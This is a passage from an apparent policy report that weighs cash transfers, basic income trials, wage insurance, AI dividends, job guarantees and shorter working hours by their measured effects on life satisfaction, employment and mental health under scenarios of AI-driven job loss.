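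Over the three years, recipients' life satisfaction rose by 0.35 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. That is about 0.7 points, using the Gallup standard deviation of 1.94 points for rich countries. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because life satisfaction varies less among people of similar age, income and living arrangements than across a whole population. Mental health improved by 0.31 standard deviations and the sense of purpose by 0.25. None of these gains faded during the payments. An index combining all three measures was 0.38 standard deviations higher during the payments and still 0.36 higher eighteen months after the last one. Only the gain in satisfaction with income faded as adaptation predicts. It halved over the three years and was no longer statistically significant after the payments stopped.

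Savings probably explain some of this persistence. German recipients saved about 450 euros a month more than the comparison group, or about 16,000 euros over three years, so they still had money to draw on when the payments ended. American recipients saved very little. Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* that the money raised spending in the short run but may not have improved young, low-income households' finances for long. The German recipients also gave more to friends, family and charity, spent about 1.3 more hours a week with friends, and felt more in control of their lives.

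The size of the German effect is uncertain. The estimate rests on 107 people, who came from more than two million volunteers for a basic income study. About half of the participants supported a universal basic income before the trial began, and recipients knew that favorable results would help the cause. Bohmann and colleagues registered a plan to measure stress from hair samples, but too few people provided them, and the plan did not list the survey questions that produced the main results. Disappointment in the comparison group explains little of the gain in life satisfaction, because that group's answers fell by only 0.08 standard deviations while recipients' rose by 0.28. It could explain more of the gain in purpose, where the comparison group's decline accounts for over half the difference between the groups.

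| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients / comparison group | 1,000 / 2,000 | 107 / 1,580 |
| Share with a job at the start | 58% | 94% |
| Rise in household income | About 17% | About 62% |
| Change in life satisfaction, in points | −0.04 (−0.14 to 0.06) | +0.7 (0.4 to 1.0) |
| Change that a β of 0.4 predicts | +0.06 | +0.19 |
| Change in employment | 4.1 percentage points lower | None found |
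| Change in weekly hours | 1–2 fewer | 1.3 fewer |

*Sources: Vivalt and colleagues; Bohmann and colleagues; Bernhard and colleagues for German employment and hours. The German income figure compares the payment with average income at the start. Income rises and predictions are calculated.*

Bohmann and colleagues think the main difference is who controlled the money. American recipients lived in households of three on average and shared the payment, whereas each German recipient could decide alone how to use it. They cite a Ugandan study in which cash did not improve adolescent girls' mental health when the girls had to spend it on their families' needs. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), a brief by researchers who helped evaluate the German pilot, also treats personal autonomy as central to the effects of such payments. Germany's health insurance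 and safety net may also have left recipients free to spend the money on improving their lives, while Americans faced medical bills and unstable incomes.

They also suggest that Americans lost some of the benefit by working less. That can explain very little, because even if the 4.1% of recipients who stopped working each lost the full δ of 0.5, the average would fall by only 0.02 points.

The German payment was about three times as large as the American one in logs, so the same β predicts three times the gain. The actual gain was far larger, and the remaining half a point could come from security and independence, from chance, or from recipients' enthusiasm for the project. This result doesn't justify applying a β of 1.4 to everyone. It suggests instead that a predictable personal income can be worth more to some people than the log formula allows, especially people who already have a job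 and live alone.

### What the payments do to work

The German companion paper, *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025), used employers' reports to the social security system rather than recipients' own answers. It found no change in employment, though about 3% of recipients moved to part-time work and another 3% enrolled in training or education. The employment estimate could be wrong by five percentage points in either direction, so the German trial does not rule out a fall as large as the American one. Taxes and social contributions fell by about 90 euros a month per recipient, or 7.5% of the payment, compared with about 4% in the American trial, where recipients paid little tax on their earnings.

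Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients and their partners worked fewer hours, and that households earned about 28 cents less for every dollar of the payment. Recipients spent most of their extra free time on leisure. Those out of work stayed out for an average of 8.6 months instead of 7.8, but the jobs they found had no better pay or working conditions, and the trial can rule out even small improvements.

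Two reviews of American pilots reach opposite conclusions about work. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) includes 122 pilots since 2017, of which 30 were randomised and reported employment. On average, those 30 raised employment by 0.8 percentage points, but the four with at least 500 recipients lowered it by 3.2 points. *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from the Economic Security Project, which promotes guaranteed income, covers more than 40 pilots. It concludes that cash strengthens employment, partly because full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of programmes.

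The large trials deserve more weight. Half of the randomised pilots had 151 recipients or fewer, and an employment estimate from a trial of that size can be off by about eleven percentage points. On average, 37% of participants dropped out. Counting programmes gives a pilot with 100 recipients the same weight as one with 1,000. The memo also includes pilots without a randomised comparison group, where a rise in employment may not be due to the cash, because people who join when they are short of work would often have found more anyway.

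Finland's trial in 2017 and 2018 compared unemployed people on a basic income with others on ordinary unemployment benefits. Bernhard and colleagues report that the basic income had no effect on employment, which offers some reassurance to a government worried that unconditional payments would make unemployed people stop looking for work. The trial mainly tested removing conditions rather than adding money, so it provides little evidence about what a large extra income would do.

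### Cash in poorer countries

Cash raises wellbeing more where people are poor. Bohmann and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by McGuire and colleagues (2022) of transfers in low- and middle-income countries, which found an average gain of 0.13 standard deviations in life satisfaction and 0.07 in mental health. The Gallup standard deviation for those countries is about 2.3 points, so the gain in life satisfaction is about 0.3 points. The transfers were usually a small fraction of the $36,000 that each American recipient got.

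Because life satisfaction rises with the log of income, the same transfer raises it more in a poorer household. At a β of 0.4, an extra 1,000 dollars a year adds 0.16 points for a household living on 2,000 dollars and 0.02 for one living on 20,000. If AI's profits accumulate in a few rich countries, sending some of them to poorer countries would raise the world's average satisfaction by far more than spending the same amount at home.

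### Unemployment benefits and the people who never claim them

In his IZA World of Labor review of unemployment and happiness, Rainer Winkelmann concludes that more generous unemployment insurance does little for the unemployed, because most of their loss is not financial. But Easterlin and O'Connor found that happiness rose more in European countries with more generous welfare policies, and Easterlin had already concluded that full employment and safety nets make countries happier.

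Both findings can be true, because a benefit also protects people who never claim it. Suppose five adults in every hundred are unemployed, and a reform raises their household income from 50% to 70% of its level before they lost their jobs. At a β of 0.4, each of them gains 0.13 points, which raises the national average by less than 0.01. Winkelmann would be right that the reform leaves most of their loss in place. But another 55 adults have jobs they could lose. Their total gain would match that of the unemployed if knowing they would not be ruined made each of them 0.012 points more satisfied. In Germany, private-sector workers lost three times that much for each extra percentage point of regional unemployment.

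This does not prove that generous benefits caused the European gains. Countries where people trust one another and their governments may vote for better benefits and also become happier for other reasons. Winkelmann's review raises a similar doubt. Unemployed people lose more satisfaction in countries with less generous benefits, but a strong work norm could explain both the low benefits and the greater unhappiness. Benefits can also remove only the fear of losing money, not the fear of losing a career or a place in society.

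Generous benefits also reduce work. If they lengthened unemployment by a tenth, as cash did in the American trial, there would be 5.5 unemployed adults per hundred instead of 5. At a δ of 0.5, that would lower average wellbeing by 0.0025 points, more than a third of what the unemployed gain from the reform. The effect could be larger, because recipients in the American trial kept their payments when they found a job and people on unemployment benefits do not. Where AI has made jobs scarce, the effect might be smaller, since searching harder would mostly change who gets each job.

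### Three ways to spend the same money

Log income allows a direct comparison of policies that cost the same. Take a hundred households whose incomes average 100,000 dollars, with 20,000 for each household in the poorest fifth, then 50,000, 80,000 and 120,000, and 230,000 for each in the richest fifth. The government has 100,000 dollars a year to spend on them, which is 1% of their income. It considers three uses:

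- **An equal payment.** Every household gets 1,000 dollars.
- **A payment to the poorest fifth.** Each of the 20 poorest households gets 5,000 dollars.
- **Wage insurance.** This pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old wage and a lower new one. Suppose ten households have fallen from 100,000 dollars to 80,000 because a worker lost a job and took a worse one. The insurance pays half the loss, or 10,000 dollars each.

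The 20% fall is at the upper end of what studies of past layoffs find. For the poorest fifth, log income rises by ln(25,000 ÷ 20,000) = 0.223. The average rise over all hundred households is 0.045, and multiplying by 0.4 gives a gain of 0.018 points. The table shows the same calculation for each policy, in thousandths of a point because the budget is only 1% of income.

| Policy | Households paid | Gain in average satisfaction | Gain for each household paid |
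|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payment | 100 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Payment to the poorest fifth | 20 | 17.9 | 89 |
| Wage insurance | 10 | 4.7 | 47 |

*Thousandths of a point of life satisfaction, at a β of 0.4. Incomes are illustrative.*

The payment to the poorest fifth raises wellbeing more than twice as much as the equal payment and nearly four times as much as wage insurance. A different β would change all the gains in proportion and leave their order the same. If the government raised the money with a 1% tax on every household's income, the tax would lower wellbeing by 0.004 points under each policy, and the gain from wage insurance would barely offset that loss.

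Wage insurance does worst because displaced office workers are still fairly well off, even after their pay falls. The calculation may understate its benefit in two ways. First, because of loss aversion, replacing lost income may be worth more than β suggests. With a β of 0.7 for these ten households, the gain is 8.2 thousandths of a point, slightly more than the equal payment provides. Second, wage insurance could encourage people to accept a new job sooner. With a δ of 0.5, each extra person in work per hundred adults adds 5 thousandths of a point. Counting one adult per household, the insurance would match the payment to the poorest fifth if it put about 2.6 more people per hundred into work, and the equal payment if it put in 0.6 more. Neither increase is likely if there are few jobs to return to. Wage insurance also pays nothing to people who find no job, who lose the most.

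Unconditional cash, by contrast, reduces work. If employment falls in proportion to the size of the payment, as a simple reading of the American trial suggests, both the equal payment and the payment to the poorest fifth would lead about 0.36 people per hundred to stop working. At the full δ, this lowers average wellbeing by 1.8 thousandths, and probably by less because they leave by choice. But a government can only restrict a payment to the poorest fifth by withdrawing it as people earn more, which gives them a further reason to work less. The advantage of targeting is therefore smaller than the table shows, though only a large fall in work would erase it.

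### Dividends and shares in AI companies

Most proposals for sharing AI's gains favour equal payments over targeted ones. Sperling estimates in *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* that the Freedom Dividend, a basic income proposed by the American politician Andrew Yang, would cost over 3 trillion dollars a year. An American Equity Fund proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would cost about 3.6 trillion. Altman had argued that countries should test basic income before technology makes it necessary, and he helped pay for the American trial of 1,000 dollars a month.

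A dividend of 3.6 trillion dollars would give each of about 270 million American adults roughly 13,000 dollars. At a β of 0.4, the two payments would add 0.17 points for a couple living on 50,000 dollars and 0.04 for a couple on 230,000. The dividend would cost about 12% of American GDP. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher than without AI, so a government could pay for it with less than half of the gains. In the substantial scenario, GDP is only 8.3% higher, so the dividend would cost more than AI had added.

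Alaska's oil dividend is the usual precedent for such a fund. It shows that a government can pay rich and poor equally for more than forty years. But the dividend was only 1,606 dollars in 2019, about an eighth of what Altman's fund would pay each adult, and it varies from year to year. Payments from an AI fund that distributed a share of profits would also vary, which matters if much of the German gain came from knowing exactly what would arrive each month. A government could smooth the payments by holding money back in good years, if voters let it.

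Universal basic capital would give everyone an equal amount of capital, such as company shares, instead of an equal income. Its main advantage is that in the extreme scenario nearly all the extra income goes to capital, so people who owned shares would gain as their jobs became less secure. But the holdings would take time to build up. If the government gave each adult 10,000 dollars of shares a year and the shares returned 5%, the first year's shares would yield 500 dollars a year and ten years' worth about 5,000. People who lost their jobs early would have little to live on, and many of the poorest would probably sell their shares.

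Sperling, who ran the White House's National Economic Council under Bill Clinton and Barack Obama, opposes all three models because they pay people regardless of need. He would spend AI revenue on new jobs in care and education, a minimum level of security for anyone who works, and help for displaced workers, including wage insurance. The equal-cost comparison supports his case for targeting, but not his case for wage insurance. Advocates of universal payments reply that voters defend programmes that benefit everyone. Sperling thinks extending benefits to the middle class would win much of the same support for less money.

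A universal payment could have another advantage that the log formula leaves out. People on means-tested benefits have to keep proving that they are poor or looking for work, which reminds them and everyone else that they have no job. A payment to all adults doesn't single them out in this way. The unemployed Germans who became more satisfied on retiring had moved from the first kind of payment to something more like the second. In the scenario where work ends, the average is about 0.12 points higher if the norm mostly disappears than if it stays unchanged. If universal payments produced a fifth of that gain, it would exceed the advantage of targeting 1% of national income at the poorest, but nobody has shown that they would have that large an effect.

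The better policy may therefore depend on how much work is left. While unemployment is around 5–12%, most people have wages, and benefits for displaced and poor households do more per dollar. If most adults stopped working, targeting would save less because most households would qualify, and the payment's label would matter more. Marinescu recommends both stronger insurance against job loss caused by AI and an unconditional income.

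### What the trials cannot test

All of the trial recipients lived among people who still worked, and most of them worked too. In the German trial, 94% had a job at the start, and people on long-term unemployment benefits were excluded. Like the studies of Swedish lottery winners, it mainly measured how extra money affects people who have jobs. Forecasters need to know how it affects people who have lost their jobs and cannot expect to find another soon.

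Recipients also knew that the payments would end after three years. Few people would give up a career for three years of payments, so a permanent payment might reduce work by more than the trials found. It might also improve wellbeing more, since recipients would not have to worry about the money stopping. These effects would change a forecast in opposite directions, and no trial has shown which is larger.

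A trial that pays a few hundred or a thousand people cannot change national prices, wages or taxes, but a national payment could. Bernhard and colleagues use a model of job search to show that even the effect on pay is uncertain. Workers with a basic income can afford to refuse bad offers, which should push wages up, but they may also accept lower pay, which would let employers keep part of the benefit. The pandemic also complicates the evidence, because it overlapped with the start of both large trials and with many of the smaller ones.

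Trial recipients became richer than their neighbours, so a forecast for a national payment needs the country-wide β instead of the individual one. At the low value of 0.1, the 0.06 points that log income predicts for the American trial would shrink to less than 0.02. But recipients of a national payment would be less embarrassed about not having a job if enough of their neighbours had stopped working too.

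## Choosing among policies that preserve or replace work

Even if cash replaces their lost pay, a person who loses a job would still be 0.5 points less satisfied with their life, on the middle estimate. A government could try to reduce that loss by guaranteeing jobs, sharing the remaining hours more widely or subsidising work that machines could do. These policies make sense only if work improves people's lives even when it brings them no extra money.

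### Paid work against equal cash in a refugee camp

Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, tested this in Bangladesh with 745 Rohingya refugees, who belong to a Muslim minority that Myanmar's army drove out in 2017. Bangladesh does not let them take formal jobs, so many have little to do. The trial recruited people aged 18 to 45 who had not worked in the past two weeks. For eight weeks, a lottery divided them, by neighbourhood, into three groups:

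| Group | People | What they did | Weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 165 | A five-minute survey each week | 50 taka (0.60 dollars) |
| Cash | 165 | The same survey | 450 taka (5.30 dollars) |
| Work | 415 | The same survey and about three days of work | About 450 taka |

On working days, people went round their neighbourhood four times and marked on picture sheets what fifteen neighbours were doing. This took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers told them the results would help aid organisations plan their services. Nearly everyone finished the work, and supervisors rarely docked pay, so the work and cash groups received almost the same amount. The payment was enough to at least double what a refugee in the camps could consume.

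| Improvement over the comparison group, in standard deviations | Work | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Stress | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Self-worth | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.29 | 0.23 |

*Source: Hussam and colleagues.*

An index of seven such measures rose by 0.21 in the work group and 0.06 in the cash group, and the gain from cash could be due to chance. But life satisfaction, the measure this forecast uses, rose almost as much with cash as with work. The difference is about 0.15 points on the 0–10 scale, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.15 to 0.45. Since both groups had the same income, this difference is a rough experimental estimate of δ, and the middle value of 0.5 lies just above the interval. This is only a weak reason to lower δ, because the job took only seven or eight hours a week and the refugees were so poor that money may have mattered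 unusually much to them. The trial gives better evidence that work protects against depression than that it raises life satisfaction.

The benefit came from doing the work as well as from having a job. Workers' wellbeing was about 0.1 standard deviations lower for each extra day since they had last worked. However, two of the benefits Jahoda attributed to jobs, time structure and social contact, seem to have mattered little. Giving some workers a calendar of all their working days in advance made no difference to their wellbeing, and workers did not talk to many more people than cash recipients did.

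People's sense of their value to their family changed more clearly. Men ranked themselves higher in their family when they worked and lower when they only received cash, while women gained about as much from either. Hussam and colleagues note that men in this community traditionally support the family. The men seem to have kept judging themselves by that standard even though the law barred them from most jobs. This fits the German evidence that high unemployment does not by itself weaken the norm to work.

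After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week of work, using a method that rewarded honest answers about the lowest pay they would accept. About 70% were willing to work for nothing. About 55% of all the workers preferred the unpaid work to receiving 200 taka, roughly the average refugee's savings, for answering a short survey (the paper's abstract gives 66%). Hope of a later job probably explains little of the benefit, because a certificate that workers could show to other employers did not improve their wellbeing. They were also not just trying to please the researchers, since they did better on memory and arithmetic tests too.

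The job was light, sociable and useful, and the employer was kind, so a tiring job with a harsh supervisor might have done less good. The trial also cannot show whether people would still want unpaid work after five years of it.

### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

*Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) evaluates a job guarantee in the Austrian village where Jahoda and her colleagues studied mass unemployment. The programme ran from October 2020 to March 2024 in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. The regional employment service offered work to every resident who had been unemployed for nine months or more. After about eight weeks of training, people could take a subsidised job with an ordinary employer or join a new social enterprise that did carpentry, gardening, renovation and similar work for the area. Everyone who was offered a job accepted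 it. One man of 60, who had made more than 600 job applications in three years, went to work on the village's historical archive.

Kasy and Lehner matched the first 62 participants in pairs by age, sex, education, health and work history, and a lottery decided which member of each pair would start four months earlier. In February 2021, the early starters had jobs and the others had just begun training. Kasy and Lehner also compared both groups with long-term unemployed people in three similar towns in 2021 and 2022.

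The early starters had an average income of 1,280 euros a month, 392 euros more than those still waiting. They scored 7.3 on a scale of recent wellbeing, converted to 0–10, and the others scored 5.8. The scale covers how cheerful, calm and rested people have felt over the past two weeks, so it measures mood rather than life satisfaction. Only 42 people answered, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to three points.

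Money alone would probably not produce so large a gain. The extra income raises log income by 0.37, which at a β of 0.4 adds 0.15 points of life satisfaction, and income seems to affect mood less than it affects life satisfaction. But without a group that received equal cash, like the one in Bangladesh, we cannot tell how much of the gain came from the job. Symptoms of depression and anxiety also did not clearly improve, which is odd if wellbeing rose by 1.5 points. The true effect is probably positive but smaller.

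The results on social contact are mixed. The early starters had met about nine new people in the past month, compared with four among those waiting. But they had hardly more people to talk to about work, and a year later participants had no more such contacts than people in the other towns. They did feel more active and more valued by their friends. In both Marienthal and the refugee camp, work improved people's sense of their own standing more reliably than it expanded their social circle.

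People still waiting for their jobs rated their social status about 0.1 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than unemployed people in the other towns. This comparison is weaker evidence than the lottery because only about a third of the people approached in those towns replied. If it is right, the promise of a job helps people before the job begins. A guarantee could also reassure people who are still employed, who suffer most of the loss in the extreme scenario with shared income. If half of the 4.9 extra unemployed adults per hundred took guaranteed jobs and recovered all the wellbeing they had lost for reasons other than income, the national average would rise by 0.01 points. If the guarantee also removed a quarter of the fear among people with jobs, the average would rise by another 0.03.

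Until the end of 2022, the programme cost 388 euros a month more per participant than ordinary support, almost exactly what participants gained in income. Giving participants the same increase in cash would therefore have cost the government about as much, but the town would not have got their work. Short-term unemployment did not rise relative to similar towns, so guaranteed jobs do not seem to have displaced ordinary ones on a large scale.

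An office worker who loses a job to AI might gain less from the same job than the participants did. The participants had been unemployed for an average of four and a half of the previous ten years. The minimum wage they earned was less than half the local average, so an accountant might see the job as a demotion.

### Shorter hours for everyone

If a few hours of paid work a week provide most of the wellbeing benefit of a job, a country could share the remaining hours instead of creating jobs. *A shorter working week for everyone* (Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses British data to estimate how much paid work people need for their wellbeing. According to The Idler, the study followed more than 71,000 people over nine years. Those who went from no paid work to eight hours or less a week became 30% less likely to have mental health problems, and longer hours brought no further improvement.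 Kamerāde, quoted by the University of Cambridge, concludes that if work becomes scarce, societies should redistribute hours so that everyone can have some work.

Selection could produce much of this pattern. People often take a small job because they are recovering from an illness, so better health may lead to the job. Many people who work eight hours a week also chose those hours because they are studying, raising children or living on a pension or a partner's wage. They would probably feel differently if they wanted forty hours and could get only eight. The refugee trial gives some independent support for the idea that a small job improves mental health, since a lottery gave people less than eight hours of work a week and their mental health improved. But nearly everyone around them also had few hours of work, whereas a British worker with a one-day job compares it with a full-time career.

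The quality of people's jobs may matter more than their hours. Wang, Kamerāde and Burchell (2022), in *What matters more for employees' mental health*, used a 2015 European survey and found that employees' hours were hardly related to their mental health, while job quality was, especially how meaningful the work was. If AI took over the interesting parts of a job and left workers checking its output all day, a shorter week would not make up for the change.

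Trials of the four-day week cover people who already have jobs. In 2025, Fan, Schor and colleagues reported on 141 organisations in six countries that cut hours for six months without cutting pay. Burnout fell, and job satisfaction and mental health improved, compared with employees at 12 companies that kept their usual hours. But the organisations volunteered and were not randomly assigned to cut hours. Those that expected the change to work were probably the most likely to sign up, and employees who hoped to keep their extra day off had a reason to report that it was going well. The trials also do not show whether shorter weeks create jobs for unemployed people, and an employer who gets the same output in four days has no need to hire anyone.

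Sharing work would require modest cuts in hours at first. In the extreme scenario, spreading the remaining work over everyone who had a job before would shorten a 40-hour week to about 37 hours. If pay fell in proportion, each worker would lose about 0.035 points at a β of 0.4, or 0.02 averaged over all adults. Leaving 4.9 more adults in every hundred unemployed on half their household income would lower the average by nearly twice as much, even ignoring fear among the others. In the scenario where work ends, the same calculation gives everyone about ten hours a week, slightly more than Kamerāde and colleagues' threshold.

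These calculations treat workers as interchangeable, but a laid-off software developer cannot take over the hours a nurse gives up. Firms would also have to train and manage more people for the same output. Work sharing is most practical within an occupation where demand has fallen, before workers there are laid off.

### When to subsidise work that machines do more cheaply

If machines could do nearly everything for less, any remaining jobs would need someone to pay extra for them. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, study how a government maximising total wellbeing would divide work and income as machines approached that point. It would phase work out gradually, beginning with people whose work produces little and who like their jobs least, because they gain most from free time. Others could keep working for the sake of the work itself while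 living on benefits or income from capital.

That work makes someone happier is not in itself a reason to subsidise it, because a person who knows they enjoy a job will do it for low pay or for nothing. Korinek and Juelfs see a case for encouraging work when it also benefits other people, for example through social ties or political stability, or when people underestimate how much good it does them.

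Suppose a machine can do an hour of work for 2 dollars, so no employer will pay a person more than that. After weighing the enjoyment against the effort and lost free time, the person would want 5 dollars. Without a subsidy they stay at home, which is the better outcome if nobody else is affected, because their work would save only 2 dollars and they would need 5 to make up for doing it. If the hour also brings other people benefits worth 4 dollars, the total gain is 2 + 4 − 5 = 1 dollar, and a subsidy of 3 dollars is worth paying. The same calculation applies if the person would get 4 dollars' worth more enjoyment from the work than they expect.

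The refugee trial suggests that people recognise the value of work once they have tried it, since most were willing to continue unpaid. This weakens the argument that work needs a permanent subsidy because people misjudge its value. But Hussam and colleagues note that the refugees could have organised a similar activity themselves but had not. They may have needed someone to create the role, check the work and want the result. A government could therefore do some good by organising work, even where it does not need to pay much for it.

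The trial also raises a problem for the order in which Korinek and Juelfs would phase out work. The refugees' labour had very little market value, yet many of them were willing to give up money to work. A government that took low wages as a sign that people would be happy to stop working could choose the wrong people. Asking people whether they want to stop would be safer, and it would fit the American finding that people who chose to retire when pension rules allowed it gained a sense of purpose.

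While most adults still work, a subsidised job could greatly benefit other people, because on the middle estimates the spillover from unemployment is about six times the loss to the unemployed themselves. If the job prevented even part of that spillover, it could be worth much more to the country than to the person doing it. Where few people work, subsidised jobs could harm others by helping to sustain the expectation that everybody should work. Korinek and Juelfs also think that in the long run a government might do better by providing the benefits of work in other ways.

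### Pointless jobs, compulsion and unpaid alternatives

Sperling argues that there is plenty of useful work that nobody pays for, in reply to critics who worry that governments would invent pointless work under a job guarantee. For example, the United States has only about 1.5 million skilled support workers for 8 to 16 million people with disabilities such as autism and cerebral palsy, and one school psychologist for every 1,127 pupils. He estimates that 20 million such jobs would cost $75,000 each per year. At that rate, hiring the roughly 13 million extra Americans who are unemployed in the extreme scenario would cost about $1 trillion a year, or 3% of today's GDP.

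Workers also find meaning in jobs that outsiders dismiss. Hussam and colleagues cite a study by Soffia, Wood and Burchell in which 94% of people in occupations that sociologists had called useless or alienating said their work was meaningful. But these people could believe that somebody needed their work, and the refugees had been told that theirs was needed. Nobody has tested a job whose holders know that an available machine would do it better. Care and teaching are the best candidates for guaranteed jobs because people may go on wanting a human to do them, but if that demand disappeared, the jobs would no longer have a purpose.

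Matching people to such work would also be hard on a national scale. The Marienthal programme had only 112 eligible people in three and a half years and fitted jobs to their health and interests. A separate interview study concluded that the programme's benefits depended on this matching. A rushed programme for 13 million people might send laid-off accountants to look after patients, who deserve carers who want the job.

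A job guarantee can also become an obligation, because once a government offers everybody a job, voters may ask why anyone who refuses it should receive benefits. At Marienthal, nobody lost benefits for refusing a job, but the training was compulsory. If officials could cut off people who declined, a guarantee might recreate the pressure that long-term unemployed Germans seem to have been relieved to escape when they retired. Kasy and Lehner noted in slides from 2023 that an unconditional alternative gives the worst-off bargaining power with employers and officials. Letting people refuse a guaranteed job without losing a basic income would keep that protection, but it would cost more.

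Volunteering or caring for relatives might give people the same sense of being useful without a wage. The refugees' willingness to work unpaid supports this, since it suggests that by the end most of them did not value the work for its pay. But they had first held the role as a paid job with an employer, so an unpaid role would probably have to resemble a job in other ways, with regular hours and someone who notices absences. No trial has compared such a role with a paid job. Unpaid care also falls mostly on women, so a government that relied on it could reduce men's joblessness on paper while leaving women with more work.

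### Which policy suits which future

The best policy depends on whether there will be jobs to return to and whether people still expect one another to work. For people between jobs, the aim is to shorten their time out of work. One model is Marienthal's hiring subsidy, which paid an employer's whole wage cost for three months and two thirds of it for the next nine. Replacing work is better than preserving it only when most adults have no prospect of a job and the expectation to work has begun to weaken.

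| Situation | Closest scenario | Policies that fit best | Why | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary displacement | Substantial | Unemployment benefits, hiring subsidies, shorter hours instead of layoffs | Jobs still exist, and the full δ applies until people find one | Firms may take subsidies for people they would have hired anyway |
| Lasting partial unemployment | Extreme | A voluntary job guarantee in care, education and local services; a shorter standard week; cash for poor and displaced households | The norm to work is intact, and fear among people with jobs is the largest loss | The evidence comes from one small town, and displaced professionals may not want the jobs |
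| Little paid work for anyone | Work ends | A secure income for all, a recognised status like retirement, organised unpaid roles, and a few paid hours for those who want them | Money is plentiful, and subsidising jobs could keep the norm alive | The norm may outlast the jobs, and nobody has tested unpaid roles as a replacement |
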